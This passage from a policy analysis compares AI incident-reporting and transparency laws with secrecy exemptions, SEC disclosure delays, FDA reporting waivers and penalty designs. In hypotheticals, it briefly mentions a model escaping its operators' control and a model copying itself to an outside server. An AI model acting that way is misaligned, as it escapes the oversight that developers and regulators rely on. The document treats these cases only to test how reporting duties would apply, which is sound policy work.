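The other lawsuit was against the Air Force, and it failed. Secretary of the Air Force Sheila Widnall invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets out of a court case. She claimed it for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She also relied on the "mosaic theory", the idea that facts that look harmless separately can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them. The judges read the classified explanations in private and accepted the claim.

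This privilege is absolute once a court accepts it, however badly the other side needs the evidence. The workers could not try to prove that the base had hazardous waste, so the court dismissed their case. RCFP reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

In the suit against the EPA, the government argued that the criminal law against disclosing classified information overrode the duty to publish, since otherwise the head of the EPA could face charges for obeying environmental law. The Ninth Circuit refused to decide the question because the exemption had already removed the conflict. A developer that learned of stolen weights in a classified briefing would also have no ruling on whether secrecy overrides its duty to report.

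Presidents kept renewing the exemption. The 1999 renewal (Federal Register, 1999) and President George W. Bush's renewal (White House, 2002) repeat the central sentence of Clinton's original almost word for word. Both treat the exemption as lasting the full year that the act allows. In the 2002 document, Bush also denied implying that the base would have to disclose classified information without an exemption. The annual limit required a president to take responsibility for the decision each year, but he did not have to show that the reasons for secrecy still applied.

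Groom Lake is a good model for what an exemption should cover. Clinton kept the reports from the public while another agency continued to inspect, and a frontier AI law could likewise exempt a named model from publication but not from testing or filing. It is a poor model for how oversight should start, because the EPA inspected only after private citizens sued, and the privilege would make a similar suit against the Air Force very hard to win. The same team of Justice Department lawyers also represented both the Air Force and the EPA, its inspector. The court found no reason to disqualify them, but the arrangement shows how hard it is for one part of the executive branch to police another. An Under Secretary of Commerce reviewing a model used by the Defense Department would be in a similar position.

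### The SEC's limited delays

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has an exemption with stricter controls. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A company can delay only if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would create a substantial danger to the public or to national security, and notifies the SEC in writing before the deadline. Asking for a delay does not extend the deadline.

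*The DOJ FBI Release Guidance Regarding New Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes how the Attorney General can grant a delay of 30 days, then another 30, then a final 60. The final 60 days are available only for a national-security risk, not for public safety. After 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC itself. If the Attorney General decides before a delay ends that the risk has passed, the company has four business days to file, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2024).

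Government agencies can also request a delay in coordination with the company, according to the Justice Department's announcement of its guidelines. The guidelines disappointed many federal contractors, who had expected the exception to apply broadly, according to LexBlog. *Department of Justice Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023) bases the decision mainly on whether disclosing the incident publicly would be dangerous, rather than on whether the incident itself is. The department expects disclosure to be dangerous less often than the incidents themselves, and notes that prompt disclosure frequently benefits public safety and national security.

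Frontier AI laws should adopt that distinction. An alarming success rate in a biology trial may be safe to publish, but a list of flaws that a model found in hospital software would be dangerous to publish until the hospitals had fixed them.

Companies use the SEC rule, though apparently not often. *Cybersecurity* (Ervine, 2024), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the rule had been invoked "several times" by June 2024. Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official responsible for the decisions, spoke of "a number of occasions" but gave no figure. There appears to be no official running count, so outsiders cannot tell how often the department refuses.

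AT&T is the best-known example. The company learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 64 days after the first approval. Customers waited about twelve weeks in all, but the delay ended, and the company's filing gave the dates of both approvals.

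Under the same steps, the company that supplied a defence version on 1 March could keep its transparency report secret until 31 March, then 30 April, and finally 29 June, with official approval each time. The FRONTIER Act lets the company decide alone and sets no final date. The bill is better in one respect, because the Under Secretary receives the report at the start, while the SEC and investors wait for the company's filing. Congress could keep the early filing and require an official to approve each extension.

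These time limits would not force anyone to publish classified information after 120 days. A separate SEC rule bars classified information from companies' filings and takes precedence over the cyber rule, according to Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks*. A frontier AI law would need a similar provision. Without one, agencies might refuse to let developers include classified information in their reports, even in the copies meant for officials.

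### Cleared readers for secret reports

The government has good reasons for secrecy about some deployments. The mosaic theory is most convincing for details such as the languages a model supports, which a FRONTIER Act transparency report must list. If an intelligence agency's version supported a language spoken in only one region, that detail could show a foreign government where the agency was working.

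Some tests also depend on classified knowledge. Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, to test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic stated in its 2025 report on Claude 4 that it does not publish the results. The company may not have the complete results, since the agency's questions could reveal weapon designs. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of their reports but does not require other agencies to pass on their test results.

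Khan sees a serious practical problem in applying the government's classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers to model evaluation. No developer can match these resources, but the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them "do not currently exist in usable form". Khan thinks putting these in place may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

The argument against relying on secrecy alone is that officials can classify information to hide their own failures. Helen Frost, the widow in the Groom Lake case, alleged that the Air Force was concealing environmental crimes. Her claim never went to trial, so the public still cannot tell whether she was right. Cleared reviewers reduce this problem because they can examine the evidence without publishing it, as the EPA's inspectors did.

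Reviewers also need some distance from the agencies that use the model. The National Security Agency, which would test models under the pending American AI Security Act, has the clearances and the technical skill. But it also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it might want the abilities it is assessing. A separate team at the Commerce Department would have less reason to play down a danger, but its staff would need clearances.

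The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the largest developers to give their private verification organizations unredacted access to whatever they reasonably need, but a company cannot lawfully show classified material to someone without a clearance. The bill lets developers impose security rules on compliance auditors to protect national security, but it lets them impose such rules on verification organizations only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A verification organization must at least describe any important limits on its access in its report, so officials would know that it had not examined the defence version of a model. Congress could then require a cleared government team to examine that version instead.

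Inspectors general, who can investigate their own federal departments and report to Congress, offer another check. The Defense Department's inspector general could examine whether the department had used "lawful activity" to cover an experiment that its lawyers had never approved. The Secretary of Defense can stop such an investigation to protect national security, but Congress must be told and the Secretary must give reasons. The office is less independent than these rules suggest. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the notice that the law required.

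Classified annexes let people outside the executive branch read secret reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, notices of emergency orders would go to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, but not to the armed services and intelligence committees, which have long experience with classified material and oversee the agencies most likely to use a secret model. Congress could add those committees. It could also allow a classified annex to the annual incident report, so that the Under Secretary would not have to omit national-security incidents completely.

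The Under Secretary could also publish the number of deferred transparency reports each year and the age of the oldest. The public could then see whether a temporary delay had become permanent without seeing the reports themselves, and a foreign government would learn very little.

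## Exemptions added after a law is passed

A reporting duty can shrink without being repealed. An agency can raise the threshold for coverage or waive the duty for particular companies. A regulator can accept reports filed under another regime in place of its own. A higher level of government can override the law. Officials may have good reasons for these changes, but the changes attract less attention than a repeal would and leave the statute looking intact.

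### A threshold that can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds for training compute, revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision, and an increase cannot take effect for at least 180 days. The bill does not limit the size of an increase. Raising the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would end every reporting duty for developers whose largest models' training compute falls between those two figures.

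Some increases in the thresholds would be reasonable. Inflation gradually lowers the real value of a $50 million revenue threshold, and cheaper chips will let more companies train models using 10²⁶ operations. If a hundred companies did so and most of their models were harmless, reviewers could miss the few reports that mattered.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then in two years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold, could match a model trained at the threshold today. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency and to choose the level "best calculated" to cover dangerous models. But an Under Secretary who concluded that the right level was 10²⁵ could not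 lower the threshold and would have to ask Congress for a new law. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes increases as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but an increase can only exempt developers from the law.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants above a certain size must tell the EPA each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law relies on neighbours, journalists and investors to react to the releases, and doesn't limit them itself.

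*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first released the data, in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Disclosure accounts for only part of this decline, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The reporting threshold also exaggerated the improvement, since a plant that drops just below it stops reporting and seems to have stopped polluting. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

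Since the mid-1990s, some plants had been able to file a short form that named a chemical but gave no quantities. A plant qualified if its total waste of the chemical, including what it recycled or treated, was no more than 500 pounds a year. In December 2006 the EPA raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, as long as the plant released no more than 2,000 pounds of that. It also allowed short forms for some persistent poisons, such as lead and mercury, if the plant released none and had no more than 500 pounds of other waste.

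If a plant's releases of a solvent rose from 600 to 1,900 pounds in a year, its neighbours could see the increase under the old rule, but under the new one the plant could file identical short forms for both years. The EPA argued that the change affected less than 1% of releases nationally by weight, but that figure shows little about the effect on any one town. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2007 that more than 22,000 detailed reports could become short ones, and that over 3,500 plants would no longer have to give any quantities. The EPA estimated that industry would save about $6 million a year.

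Twelve states sued, but Congress cancelled the rule before the case was decided, in an appropriations act signed in March 2009. The old limits returned for reports covering 2008. Plants had already used the looser rule for two years of data. A higher compute threshold for AI could mislead readers, as happened with the plants in Massachusetts, because the number of reported incidents would fall even if nothing had become safer.

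### Alternative summary reporting at the FDA

A waiver relaxes the reporting duty for particular companies without changing the threshold. Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. Its regulations let it approve other arrangements for individual companies, and from the late 1990s it used this power to run a programme called alternative summary reporting. Approved companies sent periodic spreadsheets about well-known problems instead of reporting each event separately, although they still had to report deaths individually.

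The programme made sense for FDA reviewers, who learn little from repeated reports of a familiar fault. But the agency kept the spreadsheets out of MAUDE, its public database, even though a surgeon choosing between two devices would want to know how many reports each had received. In March 2019 the news service Kaiser Health News found that MAUDE had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the internal database had nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Across all devices, companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents to the internal database since 2016.

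The FDA had published guidance on the programme in 2000, but a former commissioner told the reporters that he knew nothing about it. In 2018 the agency set up a better waiver, under which companies can still summarise similar malfunctions, but the summaries go into MAUDE with the number of events each one covers. The FDA ended the earlier programme in June 2019 and released about 5.7 million old reports. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal surgery into a stricter regulatory class.

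The FRONTIER Act allows a small waiver of this kind. Large developers must summarise risks from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer proposes in writing and the Under Secretary accepts. The bill sets no maximum interval and does not require the Under Secretary to publish the agreement. California's SB 53 is looser because the developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to inform the state in writing. On a yearly schedule, a danger found the day after one summary could go unreported until the next, unless it caused an incident or the developer released the model. Outsiders might not know that the developer had stopped reporting every quarter.

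### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. It required most small American companies, and foreign companies registered in a US state, to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them. FinCEN expected reports from about 32 million companies, and filing began in January 2024.

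The act listed 23 exemptions and let the Treasury Secretary add others. To add one, the Secretary had to find that reports from a class of companies would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful for national security or law enforcement. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security also had to agree. In March 2025, after months of lawsuits over the act, the Treasury used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States.

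FinCEN made the exemption effective immediately through an interim rule and invited comments afterwards. It estimated that about 12,000 foreign companies a year would still have to report. Those companies can leave out any American owners. A foreign criminal can now avoid reporting by forming a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one.

In December 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta reversed a lower court and upheld the act as constitutional. The exempted companies still did not have to report, because the exemption didn't depend on the act being invalid. Congress probably meant the exemption power for unusual cases, but the Treasury used it to exempt more than 99% of the companies covered. The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption power, but raising a threshold that has no upper limit could have much the same effect.

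### When one law relies on another

The federal exemption also narrowed New York's LLC Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2026 and uses the federal definition of a reporting company. The legislature passed a bill in 2025 to give the state its own definition, but Governor Hochul vetoed it that December. The state law therefore covers only limited liability companies formed outside the United States.

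California's SB 53 relies on federal law more cautiously. A developer may choose to follow a designated federal incident rule instead of the state's, but it then violates California law if it breaks the federal rule. The Office of Emergency Services must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The arrangement covers only incidents, so developers would still have to publish their evaluation results under state law.

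The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would probably qualify, since they set a 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days and cover thefts of model weights even when nobody has been hurt. California would no longer receive the reports, so it could penalise a developer for failing to file with the federal government only if it found out about the failure. The state's annual summary covers only incidents its own office has reviewed, so it would presumably leave out anything filed with the federal government instead.

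Officials can also stop enforcing a strict federal rule without changing its text. Nearly three weeks before FinCEN issued its interim rule, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against American citizens or domestic companies. If the Commerce Department did the same with AI incidents, California's office might have no clear ground for withdrawing the designation, because under the statute the designation depends on what the federal standard "imposes or states".

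### Federal override of state laws

The Trump administration has already tried to override state AI laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacks that authority. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker law in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it and before any court ruled.

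Congress can override state law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk (including evaluation results), outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors evidently mean this to cover existing laws, despite the word "new". Rep. Trahan's office says in its summary that the section is aimed at statutes like those in California, New York and Illinois, and told Saxena that the bill would federalize them.

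The override has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Most of the federal duties would start later. Suppose the July text became law on 1 March 2027 and courts accepted the sponsors' view of "new".

| Duty that states could no longer enforce from 1 March 2027 | When the federal version would start |
|---|---|
| Publishing evaluation results at release | 1 March 2027, but only for tests under a framework |
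| Reporting critical safety incidents | When Commerce opens its reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
| Summarising risks from internal use | After Commerce opens a second channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
| Publishing a safety framework and hiring a compliance auditor | By 1 March 2028 for existing large developers |
| Outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | A year after Commerce licenses the first organization with room for a client, for the largest developers only |

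The first row has a gap in coverage. Federal law would not require a framework until March 2028, so a company could withdraw the one it had published for California and have no results to disclose for a year.

If a model escaped its operators' control and injured someone on 1 April 2027, California would normally require a report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. With both laws overridden and no federal channel open, the developer would not have to report the incident to any American government, except that it would have to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of further injury. CISA's unfinished cyber rule suggests that this gap could last for years, although opening a reporting channel is much simpler than writing that rule.

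The override would also affect developers that the federal duties don't cover, because its incident clause applies to safety or security incidents involving any "AI model", not just a frontier model. Federal law would not require a developer below 10²⁶ operations to report stolen weights, and states could not require it either. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, the same would be true of more companies.

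State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal incident reports, which would return some of the information to the states. They would opt in under regulations issued by the Under Secretary, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" issue them. Without those regulations, states might have no clear way to opt in.

Developers might challenge the federal disclosure rules as compelled speech under the First Amendment. If they won, a court would normally strike down only the invalid sections, so the ban on state laws could remain with no federal disclosure requirements to replace them.

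States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, and could set conditions for the AI systems they buy. California could perhaps demand evaluation results from any company seeking a state contract, although a developer could avoid that by not selling to the state.

### Arguments for one national rule

The usual argument for federal override is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made this argument at a December panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said conflicting definitions and requirements are hardest on small businesses. Broadband Breakfast reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.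 About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with reporting evaluations.

Only three states have frontier reporting laws, and the laws are closely related. Filling in three incident forms is a trivial cost for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, but duplication has more serious drawbacks. A report on how intruders stole a model's weights is itself sensitive, and each additional agency that holds a copy increases the risk of a leak. Few people can interpret a biology evaluation, and three states may not be able to hire enough of them.

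These are reasons to have one filing and one expert reviewer. Congress could arrange that without stopping states from acting when the federal system fails, as California's equivalence rule already does for incidents. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, supports a national minimum that states may exceed. According to Keith, EPIC's director Alan Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and rely on ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, a state rule generally gives way only if a company cannot obey both laws or the state rule obstructs the federal one.

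Representative Trahan's revised outline moves towards this position by sparing stronger state laws, but it would still override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would leave a gap, because California's 15-day incident deadline is weaker than the federal 72-hour one and could lapse months before the federal reporting channel opened. Whole laws would also be hard to compare. Illinois requires outside evaluation of frontier developers generally, while the federal bill would have experts judge whether safeguards are adequate only at the largest companies, though probably in more depth.

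According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June 2026 draft's freeze on state laws would have expired after three years, along with its transparency and audit duties, unless Congress renewed them. The freeze was much broader than the July bill's because it covered state rules on how companies build AI in general. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because of the freeze. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

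One of those lawmakers, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, criticised a three-year override that he attributed to the FRONTIER Act, telling the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July text has no expiry date, so states would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

### Safeguards against later exemptions

Congress could let the Under Secretary lower thresholds as well as raise them. Small developers would reasonably worry that an official could suddenly bring them under the law, but a year's notice would help, as would a spending test that exempted low-budget developers. Any increase should lapse after two years unless the Under Secretary justified it again with current evidence. Congress should also cap the size of each increase. A cap of three times the existing threshold, for example, would prevent a single decision from moving it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷.

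Waivers should also expire, and the agency should publish each one with the company's name, the duty it relaxes and the reason. Publishing that a developer reports twice a year instead of four times would not help an attacker. A company that files summaries should have to state how many events each summary covers, as in the FDA's later programme. No waiver should apply to new kinds of incidents or to fatal ones, because reviewers need the details of both.

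The override should take effect separately for each duty, and only once the federal version of that duty works. For incident reports, that would mean an open channel, staff assigned to read the reports and a tested way of sending copies to the states. Commerce should not certify its own readiness, since it might declare an unfinished system complete to meet a deadline. The Government Accountability Office could certify it instead, since the bill already requires that office to report each year on the market for verification organizations.

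State duties should become enforceable again if a court strikes down the federal version, Commerce stops enforcing it, or a higher threshold exempts a developer from it. States would not need to pass their laws again, because a federal override ordinarily makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. California would need to change its equivalence rule similarly, so that a designation ends when federal officials stop enforcing the standard.

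## Penalties for not reporting

A fine discourages a developer from hiding a test result only if hiding it would cost more than reporting it. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way of comparing the two in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, concealment pays when

G > p × F

where G is what the company gains by hiding the result, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of the penalty. For a penalty to follow, somebody has to discover the violation and an official has to bring a case and win it. If half of all violations come to light and officials successfully pursue 60% of those, p is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

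Suppose reporting an alarming biology result would delay a release by a month and cost the company $500 million in profit. To make concealment unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed about $1.67 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.3) if the chance of a penalty is 30%, or $5 billion if the chance is 10%.

Many managers would file the report even if they could profit by hiding it. Being caught can also cost a company more than the fine. If the news lowered the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $5 billion. But investors ignore many regulatory violations, so legislators cannot count on that loss to deter companies.

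### The fines in each law

California's penalty clause, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It covers missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents, false statements and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) covers the same violations but allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, uses New York's amounts and adds a developer's failure to hire its annual auditor. It also uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

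The European Commission's *Article 101* caps EU fines at 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Three of the regimes have a separate, smaller penalty for large developers that fail to register, that is, operate without a current statement of who owns and runs the company. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets this penalty at $1,000 a day.

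| Regime | Maximum for reporting failures | Registration failures | Who can be fined for reporting failures | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No registration duty | Large developers | State attorney general, in court |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day | Large developers | State attorney general, in court; a state office for registration |
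| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day | Large developers | State attorney general, in court; the emergency management agency for registration |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No separate fine | Providers of general-purpose models | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues | $10,000 a day | All frontier developers | US Attorney General, or state attorneys general who opt in |

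The state fines were originally much larger. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The version of RAISE that passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. For its most serious violations, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have limited fines to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the limit would have risen as models became more expensive to train.

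California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. The laboratory described earlier, which had spent $8 billion and earned $30 million, could therefore ignore the duty without risking a fine under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would fix this, because its penalty applies to any frontier developer.

The federal bill also has a gap at its top tier. The U.S. House of Representatives text applies the daily fine for assessment failures to a list of subsections that was probably drafted before the subsections got their final letters. The list includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which places no duties on developers. It omits the duties to keep assessment records for five years and to show officials the unredacted report. A court could order a company to comply with either duty but could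 not fine it under the bill for failing to.

The size of a fine also depends on how a court counts violations. If a transparency report omits five test results, the developer may have committed one violation or five, and none of the American texts specifies which. California courts have counted large numbers of violations under older consumer laws. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting each misleading communication as a separate violation with a $1,250 penalty. An AI developer publishes far fewer documents, so the same method would probably produce a much smaller total.

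Daily fines also give a company that has missed a deadline a reason to file late instead of never. Under the FRONTIER Act, waiting another month could cost the company a further $30 million. In California, a missed deadline is probably a single violation, so another month would cost little unless the court treated the longer delay as more severe.

### What a fine would cost a company earning $60 billion

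A hypothetical developer has yearly revenue of $60 billion, or about $6.8 million an hour. It withholds a required report for 90 days and faces a 30% chance of the maximum penalty.

| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost | Time needed to earn that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 | Under 3 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 | 8 minutes |
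| FRONTIER Act, 90 days | $90 million | $27 million | About 4 hours |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.8 billion | $540 million | About 3.3 days |

If hiding the result is worth $500 million to the company, only the European fine has an expected cost above that, and only slightly. Even this assumes that the Commission imposes the full 3%, which regulators rarely do for a first offence. The FRONTIER Act's fine would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it. At $1 million a day and a 30% chance of penalty, the company would have to withhold the report for more than four and a half years before the expected fine reached $500 million.

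A flat daily fine is a much heavier burden on small companies than on large ones. Ninety days at the maximum would cost a start-up earning $20 million a year four and a half times its annual revenue. A judge could set a lower amount, but the start-up's lawyers would have to plan for the maximum fine.

It would be better to scale the maximum penalty with the company's size. A limit of 10% of average daily revenue for each day of violation would expose the large developer to $16.4 million a day and the start-up to about $5,500. The law should use AI spending instead where that is higher than revenue. Otherwise the $8 billion laboratory would again escape a substantial penalty because it has few customers.

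### Who may bring a case

Private citizens cannot sue to enforce these American laws. New York and Illinois expressly bar such suits, and California lets only its attorney general recover the fine. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence, and might use a missing report as evidence.

Most American regimes send the reports to one office and give the power to sue to another. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot fine anyone under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would read incident reports and risk summaries but would have to leave lawsuits to the Attorney General. Illinois reduces this problem by requiring developers to report incidents to both its emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. In Europe, the AI Office receives the reports and is part of the Commission, which imposes the fines.

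A prosecutor also needs people who understand the evidence. In November 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

Under the federal bill, state attorneys general could sue only after opting in under regulations that the Under Secretary might never issue. They would normally have to send their complaint to the federal government before filing it. They could not sue if the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation. If he sued later, the court would pause the state case, which would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement could therefore end a stronger state case.

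That arrangement depends heavily on one official whom the president can dismiss. The Treasury's decision not to enforce the Corporate Transparency Act showed how quickly a federal duty can lapse when the officials in charge oppose it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress must clearly direct one or more agencies to levy penalties, so that they are not "subject to political whims". Such a direction would help, though courts are usually reluctant to make an agency prosecute. Letting states sue independently is a stronger safeguard, because several attorneys general from different parties would all have to decline to sue for the duty to go unenforced.

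### Knowledge, negligence and good faith

None of the American texts requires proof that a company meant to miss a deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If its engineers see a model copy itself to an outside server, the period begins then, even if nobody at the company concludes that this was an incident.

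The standard for false statements is more forgiving. The FRONTIER Act bans them in transparency reports only if the developer acts "knowingly", and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements even if the developer makes them unknowingly, but has the same exemption.

Suppose an analyst copies the results of the sixty-person trial into a report and types three successes instead of nine for the group that used the model. The company then publishes a finding of "no uplift". It probably hasn't violated the FRONTIER Act, because nobody knew the figure was false. In Illinois the company would have to show that the statement was reasonable as well as honest, and it might fail if nobody had checked the number it based the release on. The EU's standard is stricter still, since the Commission can fine a provider that acted "intentionally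 or negligently".

Proving what a company knows may also be hard. The scientist who ran the trial may know the true figure while the manager who signs the report does not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Another appeals court rejected that approach in 2010, in a case about false claims for government money. A developer could therefore gain by keeping its evaluators away from the people who write its reports.

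There is a good argument for giving companies some protection for honest mistakes, because evaluation results are often provisional and a company that risked a fine for every such mistake would publish as little as it could. Requiring mistakes to be reasonable already provides that protection, so the word "knowingly" mostly helps companies that avoid checking. Congress would do better to copy Illinois.

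A lie in an incident report or a quarterly summary would fall under general criminal law instead of the FRONTIER Act's ban. Under that law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would also penalise a "material misrepresentation or omission" in the report they file after each outside assessment. That clause doesn't mention knowledge, so it might cover careless omissions.

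### Injunctions, personal liability and lost contracts

An injunction, or court order to act, is often more useful than a fine because it can force a company to provide the missing information. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general seek one, and a company that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court. The state penalty clauses list only monetary penalties, so state attorneys general would have to rely on other laws for an injunction, as California's has done against OpenAI.

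None of the AI reporting regimes fines individual executives. Shareholders would bear the $27 million expected cost in the earlier example, while the manager who decided to hide the result might collect a bonus for an early release. In American financial reporting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this problem by requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, with higher limits if the act is wilful.

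Banking regulators have also pursued individuals for failing to report. In 2014 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes agency, sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram. It accused him of failing to stop agents involved in fraud and failing to ensure that the company reported them on time. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

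Such cases may lead capable people to refuse compliance jobs, or to report everything to protect themselves. A frontier AI law could reduce that risk by putting the duty to certify on the executive who approves the release rather than the safety researcher who ran the tests. The FRONTIER Act instead requires signatures from the outside auditor and the verification organization's lead assessor, but not from anyone at the developer. A verification organization that knowingly misrepresented its findings would lose its licence.

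Governments can also stop buying from a company that breaks the law. Federal agencies may bar irresponsible contractors from new contracts, usually for up to three years, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state AI laws make a missing report a specific ground for doing so. The threat could deter a developer that wanted to sell to the Defense Department. It would be less credible if the department already depended on that developer's model, because a ban would also hurt the department. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a similar power to withhold money from researchers who fail to report clinical trial results, but the health department's inspector general found in 2022 that about half of 72 NIH-funded trials had not met the reporting rules, and that NIH had kept funding the researchers responsible.

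### Clinical trials and the fines nobody paid

Those rules date from 2007, when Congress tried to stop drug companies and universities from hiding unwelcome trial results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) measured the problem by comparing 74 trials known to the FDA with what appeared in medical journals. The journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared to show that the drug worked.

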